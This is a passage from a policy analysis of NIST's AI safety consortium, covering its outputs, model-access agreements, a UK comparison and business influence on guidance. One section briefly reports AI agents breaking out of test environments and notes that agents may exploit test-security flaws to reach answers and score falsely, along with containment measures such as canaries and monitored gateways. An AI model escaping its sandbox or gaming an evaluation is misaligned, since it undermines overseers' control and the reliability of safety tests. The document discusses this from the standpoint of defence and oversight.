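That standard is easy to meet, so the argument is weaker than it first looks. It gets stronger if the hours come from people who could otherwise be writing safety tests. Someone who can lead a discussion on testing models for help with biological weapons can probably also write the test, and very few people can do either. Much of what members contribute may also be comments that NIST has to read and answer, which takes more hours.

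If convening crowds out testing, the testing centre should complete fewer evaluations when the consortium is busy. The centre had completed more than 40 by May 2026, after a long period in which FedScoop found little news of the consortium. This fits the argument, but more developers had also signed testing agreements by then, which would have raised the number. A slowdown in evaluations after the task groups resumed in August 2026 would be somewhat better evidence.

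### Six disputed questions

The two sides disagree on six questions.

1. Output: have members improved NIST's documents and tests, or could its staff have produced the same ones alone?
2. Access: has the consortium given the government models, data or test results that it could not have obtained through bilateral testing agreements?
3. Influence: whose suggestions does NIST adopt, and do the large developers get their way more often than universities and charities?
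4. Size: do hundreds of members bring knowledge that a few dozen would lack, or mostly more meetings and more objections?
5. Binding force: can a large convening lead to duties that somebody enforces, and does voluntary work prepare the way for such duties or postpone them?
6. Dependence on the government of the day: does the members' safety work continue when a new administration wants something else?

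## What the US consortium has produced

Consortium members demonstrably helped with one NIST publication, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). It is the only known output that reaches step 3 of the yardstick, where outsiders can trace members' contributions through public records. No public evidence shows that a developer or tester changed its practice because of the consortium (step 4), and nothing the consortium has produced is enforceable (step 5). Most of the members' other work either was never published or may have gone into NIST documents that don't visibly credit them.

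### Three results from 2024

At their December 2024 meeting, members presented work on a reporting template, on chemical and biological misuse, and on safeguards.

The template was meant to accompany AI 600-1, NIST's guide to applying its AI Risk Management Framework to systems that generate text, images and other content. Suppose two companies both say they follow AI 600-1. One tests its chatbot for dangerous medical advice every week, while the other held a single meeting about the problem. If both had to answer the same questions on a standard form, a customer could tell them apart. According to NIST, the members presented "key findings" on how organisations could share information through such a template. NIST's description does not make clear whether they had finished the template.

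The work on weapons covered what a model can do, who might misuse it and how, and how to design the tests. Each is of limited use without the others. A model may answer virology questions very well and still be little help to someone without a laboratory, so a test score means little unless the tester has a particular attacker in mind. NIST's summary describes the result as "identifying paths to advance the science", which sounds more like a research agenda than a working test.

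The assessment of safeguards covered models deployed as a service, which users reach over the internet while the developer keeps them on servers it controls. The developer can filter requests and cut off suspicious users, which it cannot do once people have downloaded a model. Here too the members presented "challenges and next steps", so they were probably at an early stage.

None of the three seems to have been published. NIST's summary of the meeting does not link to their text, and the agency's May 2026 announcement of the relaunch did not mention them. Two of the subjects continue in task groups described in that announcement. The revived group on chemical and biological security will "share insights" on new approaches to measurement, which does not commit it to publishing anything. A group on documentation will write templates for describing datasets, models, systems and tests, and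 these may overlap with the reporting template. But NIST did not say that either group would finish or release the 2024 work. On the public evidence, all three results reached only step 1, because members met and presented them but there is no record of anything further.

### What the publication clause promised

The contract partly explains the silence. Under clause 4.5 of the general terms, the consortium was to publish its results collectively, and members could not disclose them before then. A member that helped write an excellent test in 2024 could not post it on its own website first.

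This is a reasonable rule for joint research. It stops one company from claiming a group's work or releasing a finding that the others have not checked, and some findings about biological weapons would be dangerous to publish at all. Because of the rule, outsiders can infer almost nothing from an individual member's silence, but they can infer more from the whole consortium's silence, since the clause created an expectation of joint publications.

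How much the missing publications should increase doubts about the consortium's work depends on how likely NIST was to publish good results. As an invented example, suppose an outsider initially sees a 50 per cent chance that a given result was substantial, and that NIST would by now have published a substantial result with a probability of 70 per cent and a trivial one with a probability of 10 per cent. If nothing has appeared, the chance that the result was substantial falls to 25 per cent. But a new administration took office a few weeks after the December meeting and changed NIST's priorities. If that lowered the probability of publishing a substantial result to 40 per cent, the chance that this one was substantial falls only to 40 per cent. The example suggests that the missing publications should make people more doubtful without convincing them that the members did nothing. For the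 work on weapons, the absence of publications is even weaker evidence, since NIST might hold back even a very good result.

FedScoop complained about missing minutes and joint publications. The lack of minutes doesn't mean much, since few research projects publish them. The lack of joint publications matters more because NIST had led people to expect them.

FedScoop also overlooked the monitoring report, which NIST had published in March 2026, at least eight weeks earlier. The report gives the attendance at one consortium workshop, the questions NIST asked there and what NIST did with the answers. It is easy to miss because its title does not mention the consortium, and NIST did not mention the report when it relaunched the consortium that May. If NIST had wanted to prove the consortium useful, it would presumably have included the report, its best example, in the announcement.

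### NIST guidance on the same subjects

Members may also have contributed to guidance that NIST published under its own name. Several NIST documents from 2024 and early 2025 cover the same subjects as the five working groups. But President Biden's executive order had assigned these subjects to NIST, so the agency would have written about them even without a consortium.

The acknowledgements in AI 600-1 thank a different group, NIST's Generative AI Public Working Group, which NIST had set up with volunteers in mid-2023, before it announced the consortium. Some organisations probably belonged to both, so consortium members may have contributed to the text. But NIST published the final version in July 2024, only five months after the consortium's launch, which left members little time to influence it. AI 100-4, NIST's 2024 report on labelling and detecting AI-generated content, covers the same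 subject as one of the consortium's working groups. This overlap doesn't show that members contributed to the report, because the order had also assigned this task to NIST.

The most promising candidate is AI 800-1, the guidelines on deliberate misuse of powerful models. NIST released the second draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST, 2025), in January 2025, about a month after members had presented their work on misuse. It has a sixteen-page appendix on chemical and biological misuse and another on ways to reduce misuse. It also lists reasons why misuse risk is hard to manage: testers struggle to imitate a real attacker, the necessary expertise is scarce, and safeguards often fail when somebody rewords a request. Members could well have supplied some of this material, because they had been working on these problems.

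The consortium's members could equally have had no part in the draft. Its title page names the US AI Safety Institute as the author, and its table of contents lists no acknowledgements. NIST traces the work to the executive order and to a presidential memorandum of October 2024, which told the institute to write guidance on managing the risks the draft covers. NIST also asked the public for comments.

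AI 800-1 therefore reaches step 2, as do AI 600-1 and AI 100-4. To move any of them past step 2, someone would have to find a passage that changed between drafts and show that a working group asked for the change. Outsiders have a better chance of tracing changes to the public comments on AI 800-1, because NIST told commenters that it might have to release their remarks under the Freedom of Information Act.

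### A report that drew on a members' workshop

The history of the monitoring report is much clearer, because Rao and colleagues explain how they put it together. In April 2025, staff at the testing centre read 23 papers and drafted categories of things one might monitor. They also gave the papers' abstracts to three language models, asked each for about six categories, and adjusted the draft after comparing the results.

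NIST then held three online workshops in April and May. One was for 33 officials from federal agencies and one for 26 invited experts from outside government. A much larger one, with 157 people, was for the consortium. (These figures add up to 216, although elsewhere the authors give a total of over 250.)

At the consortium workshop, people first proposed categories of their own, before they had seen the staff's list. They then checked whether their ideas fitted the list, what it lacked and where it repeated itself. In a second session, they named things that their organisations would like to measure, even if nobody yet knew how, and described what stood in the way. Afterwards, two reviewers sorted the statements from all three workshops by theme and revised the categories in response to the feedback. The final version has six categories:

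- whether the system still works as intended
- whether its infrastructure runs reliably
- how people interact with it
- whether it is secure against attack and misuse
- whether it complies with laws and policies
- what wider effects it has on people

The acknowledgements credit the consortium's breakout groups, and the paper reports that feedback from participants changed the categories. This only just meets the definition of a traceable contribution. Readers can credit the consortium as a group but not any individual member, because NIST promised to keep every quotation anonymous. They also cannot see which categories changed, because only the final list appears. The paper pools statements from all three workshops, so a given remark may have come from an official or invited expert outside the consortium.

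Many of the remarks are practical. One participant did not know where to report a model's bad behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. Another worried about employees using AI tools on their own devices, where their employer cannot see them. Others asked who was responsible for fixing problems found by monitoring. Supporters of broad membership hoped to collect this kind of scattered knowledge, but the remarks are mostly questions, which won't make systems safer until somebody answers them.

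The monitoring report does not try to answer them. It describes its main contribution as identifying and recording the difficulties, and it notes that practitioners repeatedly asked for more guidance. It contains no procedure for developers to adopt, so it was unlikely to reach step 4 by itself.

The monitoring report may still have influenced later guidance. Participants complained in spring 2025 that nobody had told them how to report AI incidents, and in 2026 NIST held a workshop on incidents and then helped write practices for handling them. But the White House had already told NIST to work on AI incidents in its July 2025 AI Action Plan, long before the report came out, and that instruction is enough to explain the workshop and the practices.

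### What public comment would have missed

The monitoring report offers the best test of whether the consortium was necessary, because Rao and colleagues compared what people said in the workshops with published research. A larger share of the workshop statements than of the literature concerned how people interact with AI systems, such as how well a person and a system work together over time, while security took up a larger share of the literature. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected the human side of monitoring. If NIST's staff had relied on the literature alone, they would probably have given it less attention too.

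The comparison is rough because the workshop figure counts individual statements, while the literature figure counts papers with at least one relevant passage. A few talkative participants could have raised the workshop figure, while a paper that discussed the subject at length still counted only once. The results also do not separate the consortium's statements from those of other participants. According to the attendance figures for each workshop, the consortium supplied about 73 per cent of the participants, so much of the extra material probably came from its members, but the 59 other participants could have raised the same points.

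A public comment process would have supplied some of this at lower cost. An agency can publish a list of questions and ask for written answers without first writing a draft, as NIST did for its tasks under the executive order. One reply, *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recommended that outside evaluators get enough access, independence, expertise and resources to examine models properly. The consortium's working groups also covered red-teaming and the evaluation of powerful models, so NIST was already receiving expert advice on these subjects from outside the consortium. Anyone can compare a published reply with later NIST guidance, which is impossible with an anonymous remark from a workshop.

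The consortium workshop probably produced some material that public comment would have missed. People who submit written comments rarely respond to one another, whereas at a workshop a university researcher can hear why a cloud company finds a measurement impractical and suggest a different one. Commenters are also less likely to admit ignorance, since few companies would sign a public letter saying they don't know which AI tools their employees are using. NIST made such admissions easier by taking notes instead of recording the sessions and by keeping speakers anonymous.

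It is much harder to say what the consortium workshop added that an open workshop would not have. NIST held an open workshop on AI incidents on 14 May 2026, inviting developers, service providers, academics, security specialists, operators of critical infrastructure and others. According to *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (NIST, 2026), more than 400 people came from government, industry, academia and other communities, well over twice as many as attended the consortium workshop. NIST published the open workshop's findings in less than six months, while the monitoring report appeared ten months after its last workshop. The subjects and methods differed, so the consortium may not have caused the delay, but it clearly did not make the work unusually fast.

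The consortium gave NIST a list of organisations that had already said they wanted to help. Such a list is convenient for filling a workshop, and it may have brought in people who would have ignored a public invitation. But nothing in the published method required a signed contract. Members did not share confidential data or run a joint experiment, the activities supporters gave as the reason for a standing agreement. In this case the consortium seems to have been modestly better than public comment, but not visibly better than an open workshop.

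The contract may have been more valuable for work that produces no document. In slides from March 2026, NIST (2026) listed the consortium's agreement with more than 290 organisations among the arrangements that give the testing centre access to private benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and proprietary data. The same entry names several organisations, including METR, which measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks, and the research organisation RAND. It does not list which benchmarks or data came through the consortium. If a member had supplied a benchmark and the centre had used it on new models, that would reach step 4 and be more impressive than anything now on the public record. NIST could confirm such a case without revealing the benchmark's questions.

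### The task groups and the October 2026 practices

The six task groups that NIST announced in May 2026 have more specific jobs than the working groups had. Besides the groups on documentation and on chemical and biological security, one will help write a "zero draft", a preliminary standard that NIST gives to private standards organisations. It will cover how to test whether an AI system meets its design requirements and suits its intended use. Another group will develop tools for a NIST programme that assesses the risks and effects of AI. A third will work with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, on misinformation, leaks of sensitive information and faulty reasoning in language models. The group on evaluation methods will collect gaps, barriers and open questions, the same categories that Rao and colleagues used to organise the monitoring report.

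NIST expected work to resume only in August 2026, so the lack of finished products from these groups by early November means very little. The zero draft may have the best chance of changing what companies do, because buyers often write technical standards into their contracts. But the members' contribution will be hard to trace, because NIST's staff will decide what to take from the task group and the standards body will then revise the result, possibly with some of the same companies taking part. To show what the consortium added, NIST would have to publish the draft it hands over and say which parts came from members.

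The newest evidence comes from Task Group 8, which was not among the consortium's original six groups. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026). It sets out ten voluntary practices for preventing, containing and reporting incidents in which AI agents act outside their instructions during training or testing. The introduction names the three agencies as the authors. *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, from the news site ExecutiveGov, adds that members of Task Group 8 gave feedback. The group works on the capabilities, monitoring and containment of AI agents, for which Imbue had wanted standards in 2024.

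One later account seems to contradict the evidence that Task Group 8 gave feedback in October. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* covers NIST's November report on the May workshop and describes Task Group 8 as a group that NIST still plans to convene. NIST probably wrote the report some time before publishing it. According to MeriTalk, the report also describes voluntary principles for incidents during training and evaluation as a future document, although the agencies had already issued the practices by November.

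If the group started work no earlier than August, it had at most eleven weeks before the practices came out, so it probably commented on a draft the agencies had written. Those comments could still be valuable. As MeriTalk describes it, the group is for organisations that develop and test highly capable agents, and some of these have had agents break out of their tests. An engineer who has handled such an incident may know which alarm failed to go off, and would probably say so more freely in a closed group than in a public comment. Such confidential discussion is the most plausible use for the consortium that an open workshop could not easily replace.

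But "feedback" could mean anything from a rewritten section to a few corrected words, and ExecutiveGov does not report what the agencies changed in response. Developers also had other ways to reach NIST on this subject. Slides from the May workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (NIST, 2026), cover information sharing within the industry-run Frontier Model Forum.

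The practices therefore reach step 2, because there is a credible report that members helped but outsiders cannot identify any contribution they made. NIST could settle the question by publishing the draft the group saw and the changes its members requested, which would show whether they asked for stronger or weaker practices.

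## Whether governments gained access to models through the consortium

The US government has tested unreleased models from leading developers, which it obtained through separate contracts between each developer and the government's testing centre. The consortium gave NIST access to expertise and probably to some data and testing tools. Its founding contract left the most sensitive model tests to other agreements, so it broke no promise by not running them. But supporters who credit the consortium with giving the government technical access need to explain what kind of access they mean.

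Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model could help an amateur make a toxin. The tester needs a chemist to explain where amateurs usually get stuck, and someone to turn that knowledge into questions with reliable answers. The tester also needs access to the model. Anyone can open an account to use a released model or, with some models, download a copy, but only the developer can supply a model before its release or a version with its safeguards removed. Testing before release leaves time to fix problems. Removing the safeguards matters because if a model refuses every dangerous question, the tester learns little about how much it could help someone who got around the refusals.

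### What NIST asked members to bring

In its call for members, NIST (2023) asked for "expertise, products, data, and/or models". A university or a company that builds frontier models could therefore join by offering only its staff's knowledge.

Officials sometimes described a larger role for the consortium. In a memorandum with the Department of Commerce, the Department of Energy (2024) stated that Commerce had established the testing centre and the consortium to build a capability for "direct evaluations of advanced AI models", do research and publish guidance. The sentence does not separate the two bodies' roles, so the centre could have done all the testing while the consortium worked on the guidance. Still, a reader could reasonably have expected the consortium to help the government gain access to models.

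NIST still asks for models, but it tells applicants to leave proprietary information out of their letters because it will not treat anything in them as proprietary. A developer therefore can't safely describe an unreleased model in its letter and would have to offer the model later.

Members shared expertise at the 2025 workshop on monitoring, and NIST's March 2026 slides are the best evidence that they also shared data and tools.

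Members may also have supplied systems to the pilot evaluation of NIST's programme for Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). A member's participation in the pilot would suggest that the consortium helped the government gain access but wouldn't prove it, since the company might have entered independently. The government would also gain little if the system supplied was a chatbot that was already public. NIST says a consortium task group will help develop a tool kit for ARIA. This is the documented link between the two, and it doesn't give the government a model to test.

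The testing centre has often used separate contracts even for tools. DualChem, Scale AI's set of 600 questions about chemical procedures that could serve good or bad purposes, came out of a partnership between Scale and the centre that began in February 2025, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Scale tested about 30 leading models and found that they usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous. It kept the test data private so that models could not have seen it in training. The benchmark would have suited the consortium's chemical and biological group, but the centre got it through a separate agreement with Scale.

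To test systems without exposing confidential models, data or questions, the centre also signed a CRADA with OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for this purpose, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*. MeriTalk's *NIST Seeks Industry to Host AI Models for National Security Reviews* reports that when NIST needed computers for the centre to run open-weight models (models that anyone can download), it published a notice seeking companies that could host them.

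These arrangements weaken the supporters' argument that a standing agreement spares NIST from negotiating a new contract for each question. They don't show that consortium members refused to help, because a two-party contract has its own advantages. It can specify the data, staff and computers involved, and only one company's lawyers have to approve it.

### What the contract leaves to other agreements

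NIST's general terms for the consortium, from December 2023, explain why developers would not have brought many unreleased models to it. Clause 4.6 excludes testing specific models for national-security concerns from the consortium's purpose and says NIST would arrange such tests in separate agreements. NIST wrote this about eight months before the first bilateral testing agreements, so it had planned to keep this testing separate from the start.

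Under Clause 4.6, a member could still provide a model for research on measurement methods, or for tests unrelated to national security, such as whether hiring software treats applicants fairly. But the dangers that worry governments most in unreleased models, including help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, are national-security concerns. The clause therefore rules out most of the tests for which a government depends on the developer's cooperation.

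Developers would also not want their rivals to read their test results, and Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all belong to the consortium, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members*. Under clause 4.2, NIST protects them by not passing proprietary information to members outside government.

This protection should make developers more willing to share secrets with NIST, but it removes the main advantage of a large membership. If Google gave NIST confidential results, the universities and charities in the consortium could not see them, so they could not spot a mistake or suggest a better test. For such material, the consortium would work much like a two-party contract, but with terms NIST wrote to suit hundreds of organisations. A developer lending out an unreleased model will probably prefer its own contract, which can specify the version the government receives, how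 long the government may keep it and who may see the results.

Under the Federal Register notice of May 2026, NIST may set up separate groups for national-security research, choose the participants at its sole discretion and impose extra security requirements, according to PolicyRisk's summary, *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026). NIST put off deciding the requirements for classified work until after the relaunch. A separate group could bring a few trusted members much closer to the government's tests, though it might also design tests without ever receiving a model. In either case, a small vetted group would do the work, and the large membership would help mainly by giving NIST more candidates to choose from.

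### How the government got the models

Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first bilateral testing agreements in August 2024. The agreements give the centre access to major new models and cover joint research on evaluating capabilities and risks and reducing those risks, according to SoS-VO's *US AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024) quotes Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark as saying the collaboration would use the centre's expertise to "rigorously test our models before widespread deployment".

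A few months later NIST created the TRAINS Taskforce, which brings together government agencies to test advanced models for risks to national security and public safety. By May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies, according to NIST. Its members are all from government, so officials can discuss confidential results there without involving the consortium.

Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed their agreements in May 2026, and by then the centre had also renegotiated its earlier ones. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements let the government test models in classified environments. Developers frequently hand over versions with reduced or removed safeguards, and evaluators from other agencies may take part.

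The centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, or about two a month if it ran them all after the first agreements. The total is hard to interpret because NIST includes work on models that were already public and does not say how many were unreleased, how long each test took or what the results were. Forty quick checks of public chatbots would be worth much less than ten thorough tests of models without safeguards. But NIST does state that some of the models remained unreleased, whereas the public record does not show that the consortium provided access to any unreleased models.

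The consortium could have helped bring about the agreements. Anthropic had been a member for about six months when it signed, and its staff may have learned to trust NIST's staff during that time. Google and Microsoft make this explanation less convincing, because both had presumably joined from the original pool of applicants, well over a year before they signed. Growing alarm about cyberattacks or pressure from the administration could easily explain the timing instead. An account from a negotiator who credited the consortium would be much better evidence than the order of events.

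### Testing continued, but publication stopped

In June 2026, administration officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while the administration carried out a new executive order. This account comes from Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources. White House officials also told the centre to take down the May announcement of its agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The centre continued to test models internally.

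The assessments had still not resumed in November, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). The centre had a budget of $10 million a year and no permanent head. One director had lasted only days in April, his replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was filling in. Members of Congress had been asking since August why the reports had stopped.

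Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that officials at the centre had also been instructed to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that political staff could alter or tone down findings that embarrass the technology industry. Others think that working closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Nobody has shown that a finding was altered, but outsiders have little chance of noticing while the centre publishes no assessments.

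The centre still explains how to test models, but it no longer tells the public how particular models performed. It helped write the October 2026 practices on incidents, and in November NIST published the centre's draft on evaluating uplift. A hospital choosing between two chatbots, or a legislator wondering whether a new model is dangerous, mostly needs test results for the particular models.

Secret tests can still make models safer. If the centre finds that a model gives useful advice on a weapon, it can tell the developer, who can fix the problem before release. NIST says that the agreements drive "voluntary product improvements", but gives no example. The improvements are voluntary because no law obliges a developer to act on what the centre finds.

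Even with a bilateral agreement and test results, the government may ignore the findings and decide on other grounds. In the summer of 2026, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. The centre seems to have tested the model at issue only days before it went offline, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that its evaluations had little apparent influence on the decision. It describes a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders in which the centre played a minor part.

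Private evaluators may not solve this problem. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted independent firms that would examine their safety practices, but the Associated Press notes that the companies can limit these firms' access or do without their evaluations. A government body should be harder to dismiss than a private firm, but under a voluntary agreement it also depends on the developer's continued cooperation.

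### Britain tests models without a mass membership

The UK's AI Security Institute tests models from the same leading developers without a consortium of hundreds of members. Transformer found several vulnerabilities credited to the British institute in the system cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. (A system card is a report that a developer publishes with a model, describing its abilities, risks and tests.) The same cards listed none found by the American centre.

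This is good evidence that a government can gain access to frontier models without a large consortium. It also shows that developers are willing to publish some of what a government tester finds. On the five-step yardstick, the system cards let outsiders trace a finding to the institute that made it. The cards would show that developers changed their practices only if they also recorded a fix.

But the comparison doesn't show that the United States would have tested models better without its consortium. The British institute has far more money. The Associated Press puts the American centre's budget at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. Transformer puts the ratio at almost six to one, because it counts a government loan that raises the American figure to about $15 million for the year. Both estimates imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million. The British institute also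 has more than three times the staff, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI. These advantages probably explain much more of the difference than the absence of a consortium does.

The system cards may also understate the American centre's work. Some of its tests concern national security, and the results may be classified. A developer might have fixed a problem without naming the centre that found it. The centre and the British institute have agreed to share research and model testing, so American staff may have contributed to a finding that a system card credits to the British.

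Neither institute can order a company to hand over a model or delay a release, but the British one seems to have more influence across its government, contributing to the work of regulators and the National Cyber Security Centre. Its record suggests that a government wanting better model tests should first give its testers enough money and staff, and the standing to make other officials listen to them. These seem to matter much more than the number of outside organisations it convenes.

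### Whether members improved the government's tests

Supporters can reply that the consortium may have improved the bilateral tests, even though the models came through separate agreements. Suppose the centre tests whether a model can name the ingredients of a toxin. A consortium member with laboratory experience points out that amateurs find the ingredients easily and nearly always fail at a later step. The centre then adds questions about that step. The new results might show that a seemingly dangerous model gives little practical help, or that a seemingly harmless one gives more than the first test suggested.

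This is plausible, because the centre may have used members' benchmarks, and the revived chemical and biological group works on a subject the centre also tests. But neither is a known case of a member's idea changing a bilateral test.

The closest documented case is the October 2026 incident practices, on which members of Task Group 8 gave feedback. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies wrote them particularly for organisations that train or evaluate unreleased AI agents with reduced safeguards. Developers lend the centre such models, so its staff have good reason to follow the practices themselves.

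National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* advises testers to assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in a test's security. It therefore recommends letting agents connect only to approved addresses through a monitored gateway, and planting "canaries", markers that reveal when an agent has reached a place it was not supposed to. These precautions protect outsiders if a test goes wrong. They can also protect the result, since an agent that breaks into the system holding the answers may get a perfect score without having the ability being tested.

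If Task Group 8 strengthened any of this advice, its members may have made the centre's tests safer and more accurate. But the group's feedback came too late to affect the 40 or more evaluations the centre had completed by May. Any improvement would show up in later tests, and as of November the centre was not publishing their results.

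## Who shapes the guidance

Developers share their unreleased models only under bilateral contracts, but they can still help write the tests and guidance that NIST recommends to everyone else. Critics expect the richest firms to dominate this work because they can send staff to every meeting and know the most about the systems. Research on other parts of the US government offers some support for this claim, but nobody has shown that it holds for the US consortium, where outsiders can't see the drafts members receive or the comments they send back.

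### Counting the members

NIST's list of February 2024 has 225 entries. Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that organises public tests of AI systems, appears twice, so there were 224 members. The list gives only names, and sorting them by type of organisation produces these totals:

| Type of member | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 117 | 52% |
| Trade associations and other industry bodies | 14 | 6% |
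| Universities and their institutes | 38 | 17% |
| Other non-profits, including civil society groups | 52 | 23% |
| Government bodies | 3 | 1% |

Some of these classifications are debatable. The Coalition for Health AI, the Linux Foundation's AI group and MLCommons, which runs AI benchmarks, count as industry bodies, though all three are non-profits. Counting them as non-profits would lower the combined business share only from 58 to 57 per cent. Hospitals such as the Cleveland Clinic count as non-profits. Two universities have two entries each.

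So businesses have a clear majority, but most of them are not the companies that worry the critics. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI make up less than 3 per cent of the members. At least 14 entries are banks, payment companies, fund managers or financial industry bodies, and others are tiny consultancies. If members settled the guidance by majority vote, the leading developers would need support from many other members.

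A headcount also doesn't show how members are connected or how many people they represent. Microsoft is on the list, as are GitHub, which it owns, and the Frontier Model Forum, which it helped found. The AFL-CIO's technology institute is the only trade union body, and NIST listed it as a provisional member. It counts as one member, although the federation's unions represent millions of workers.

Absences are even harder to interpret. TechRepublic's *NIST Establishes AI Safety Consortium* noted the absence of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that had campaigned for a pause in AI development, but the institute may not have applied. NIST did admit other organisations that often criticise the industry, including the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Data & Society Research Institute.

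Companies often outnumber non-profits in open consultations too. *Lost in Translation* (2025) compared who answered government requests for comment on AI in three countries. In Australia, 106 firms and 65 non-profits replied, but individuals were the largest group, with 36 per cent of responses. The mix varied widely between countries, which the study attributes partly to how each government asked for input. NIST likewise shaped its consortium's membership by excluding individuals and reserving no places for underrepresented groups.

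### Who decides, and under what rules

First-come, first-served admission favours organisations that read the Federal Register every morning. A large company employs people to do this, while a local housing charity probably hears about a new consortium weeks later. The advantage was likely modest in 2023, because NIST accepted letters for more than ten weeks and the form was short. It may have mattered more if NIST had limited places, since fewer than half the applicants got in.

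Once members have joined, NIST has most of the formal power. Its general terms of December 2023 provide for steering committees. NIST picks the committees' outside members, and its consortium manager has the final authority. A developer therefore has to persuade NIST's staff, and a seat on a steering committee would give it more chances to try. No list of committee members seems to be public, so outsiders cannot check whether the seats went mostly to large firms.

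The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 is a safeguard in American law against lopsided advice. It covers groups that a federal agency establishes or uses to obtain advice. The agency must give such a group a charter and a membership "fairly balanced" in its points of view. It must also announce meetings in advance, normally open them to the public, and keep minutes that anyone can request.

NIST does not appear to have run the consortium under this Act. It took applicants in order of arrival, which is a poor way to balance viewpoints, and FedScoop found no records of the meetings. Federal News Network's *Special consortium offers AI-safety advice to government* called the consortium an "advisory group", but a journalist's description does not determine its legal status.

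NIST would have a decent argument that the Act doesn't apply. Federal rules exempt groups whose work is mainly operational, and joint research under a CRADA plausibly qualifies. They also exempt meetings where people give individual views without agreeing on collective advice, which is roughly what happened at the 2025 monitoring workshop. The argument would be weaker for a steering committee that agreed on recommendations, particularly since most of the consortium's founding tasks concerned guidance. No court seems to have ruled on this.

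If the Act did not apply, NIST had no duty to balance the membership or open its meetings to the public, though it could have done both voluntarily. Large firms would still have had an advantage under the Act, because it governs who belongs to a committee but not how many hours each member can spend preparing. Open meetings might also have discouraged developers from describing their own failures.

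### Two hundred hours a year

Suppose that following one task group properly takes four hours a week, mostly spent reading drafts, asking colleagues for facts and writing comments, with an occasional meeting. That comes to 200 hours over 50 weeks.

A charity with three employees who each work 1,800 hours a year has 5,400 staff hours, so the task group's 200 hours take up 3.7 per cent of its staff time. For a company with a 50-person policy team, the same work takes about 0.2 per cent of the team's time. The $1,000 fee is a smaller barrier than the hours, which would cost $10,000 at a hypothetical $50 an hour.

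The difference grows when a member wants to follow every task group. Joining all six of the original 2026 groups would take 1,200 hours, which is 22 per cent of the charity's time and 1.3 per cent of the policy team's. The charity will sensibly choose one group, while the company can join all six and notice when a definition drafted in one affects a test in another.

NIST's rule that newcomers must wait for a contract amendment makes this worse for small organisations. If a charity's only named participant resigns, the charity can't take part until the amendment is complete, while a company that named eight people can continue with the other seven.

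More hours don't necessarily bring more influence, though, since one good comment may achieve more than a hundred dull ones. Political scientists have studied whether resources turn into influence, mostly in federal rulemaking.

### Business influence on federal rules

For binding federal rules, researchers can compare an agency's proposal, the public comments on it and the final rule. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006), the best-known study of this kind, analysed more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. It found that only comments from business influenced the final rules, and that this influence grew as the proportion of comments from business rose.

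This is probably the best evidence for the critics. If NIST's staff respond to comments as those agencies did, critics have reason to worry that 58 per cent of the members are businesses. But an agency may follow business comments because they contain better information, so the result does not show that the public lost out. The agencies' rules were also binding, so companies had more reason to fight over them than they have with voluntary guidance.

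Attention from Congress seems to limit interest groups' influence on regulations. Yackee (2006), in *Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations*, found this effect using 40 rules and 1,444 comments from interest groups, but found no such effect for presidential attention. Members of Congress rarely read drafts about measurement methods, so their attention is likely to be a weak constraint on interest groups' influence over most of NIST's guidance.

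The influence of lobbying also depends on whether anyone argues the other side. In *Influence and the Administrative Process*, Haeder and Yackee (2015) examined more than 1,500 rules reviewed by the White House budget office. They found that rules were more likely to change when only business groups lobbied, but found no such effect when only public interest groups did. Lobbying seemed especially effective when different kinds of group agreed.

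This last result offers some support for a broad consortium. A university or civil rights group in the same task group as a developer can find allies there and object before the developer's view becomes the only one NIST hears. Maraam Dwidar of the University of Texas found that agencies respond especially to coalitions of varied organisations, according to the Niskanen Center, a think tank that interviewed her. A small charity could partly make up for the hours it can't put in by signing a joint comment with a hospital and a software company. It would benefit only if it had chosen that task group out of the six.

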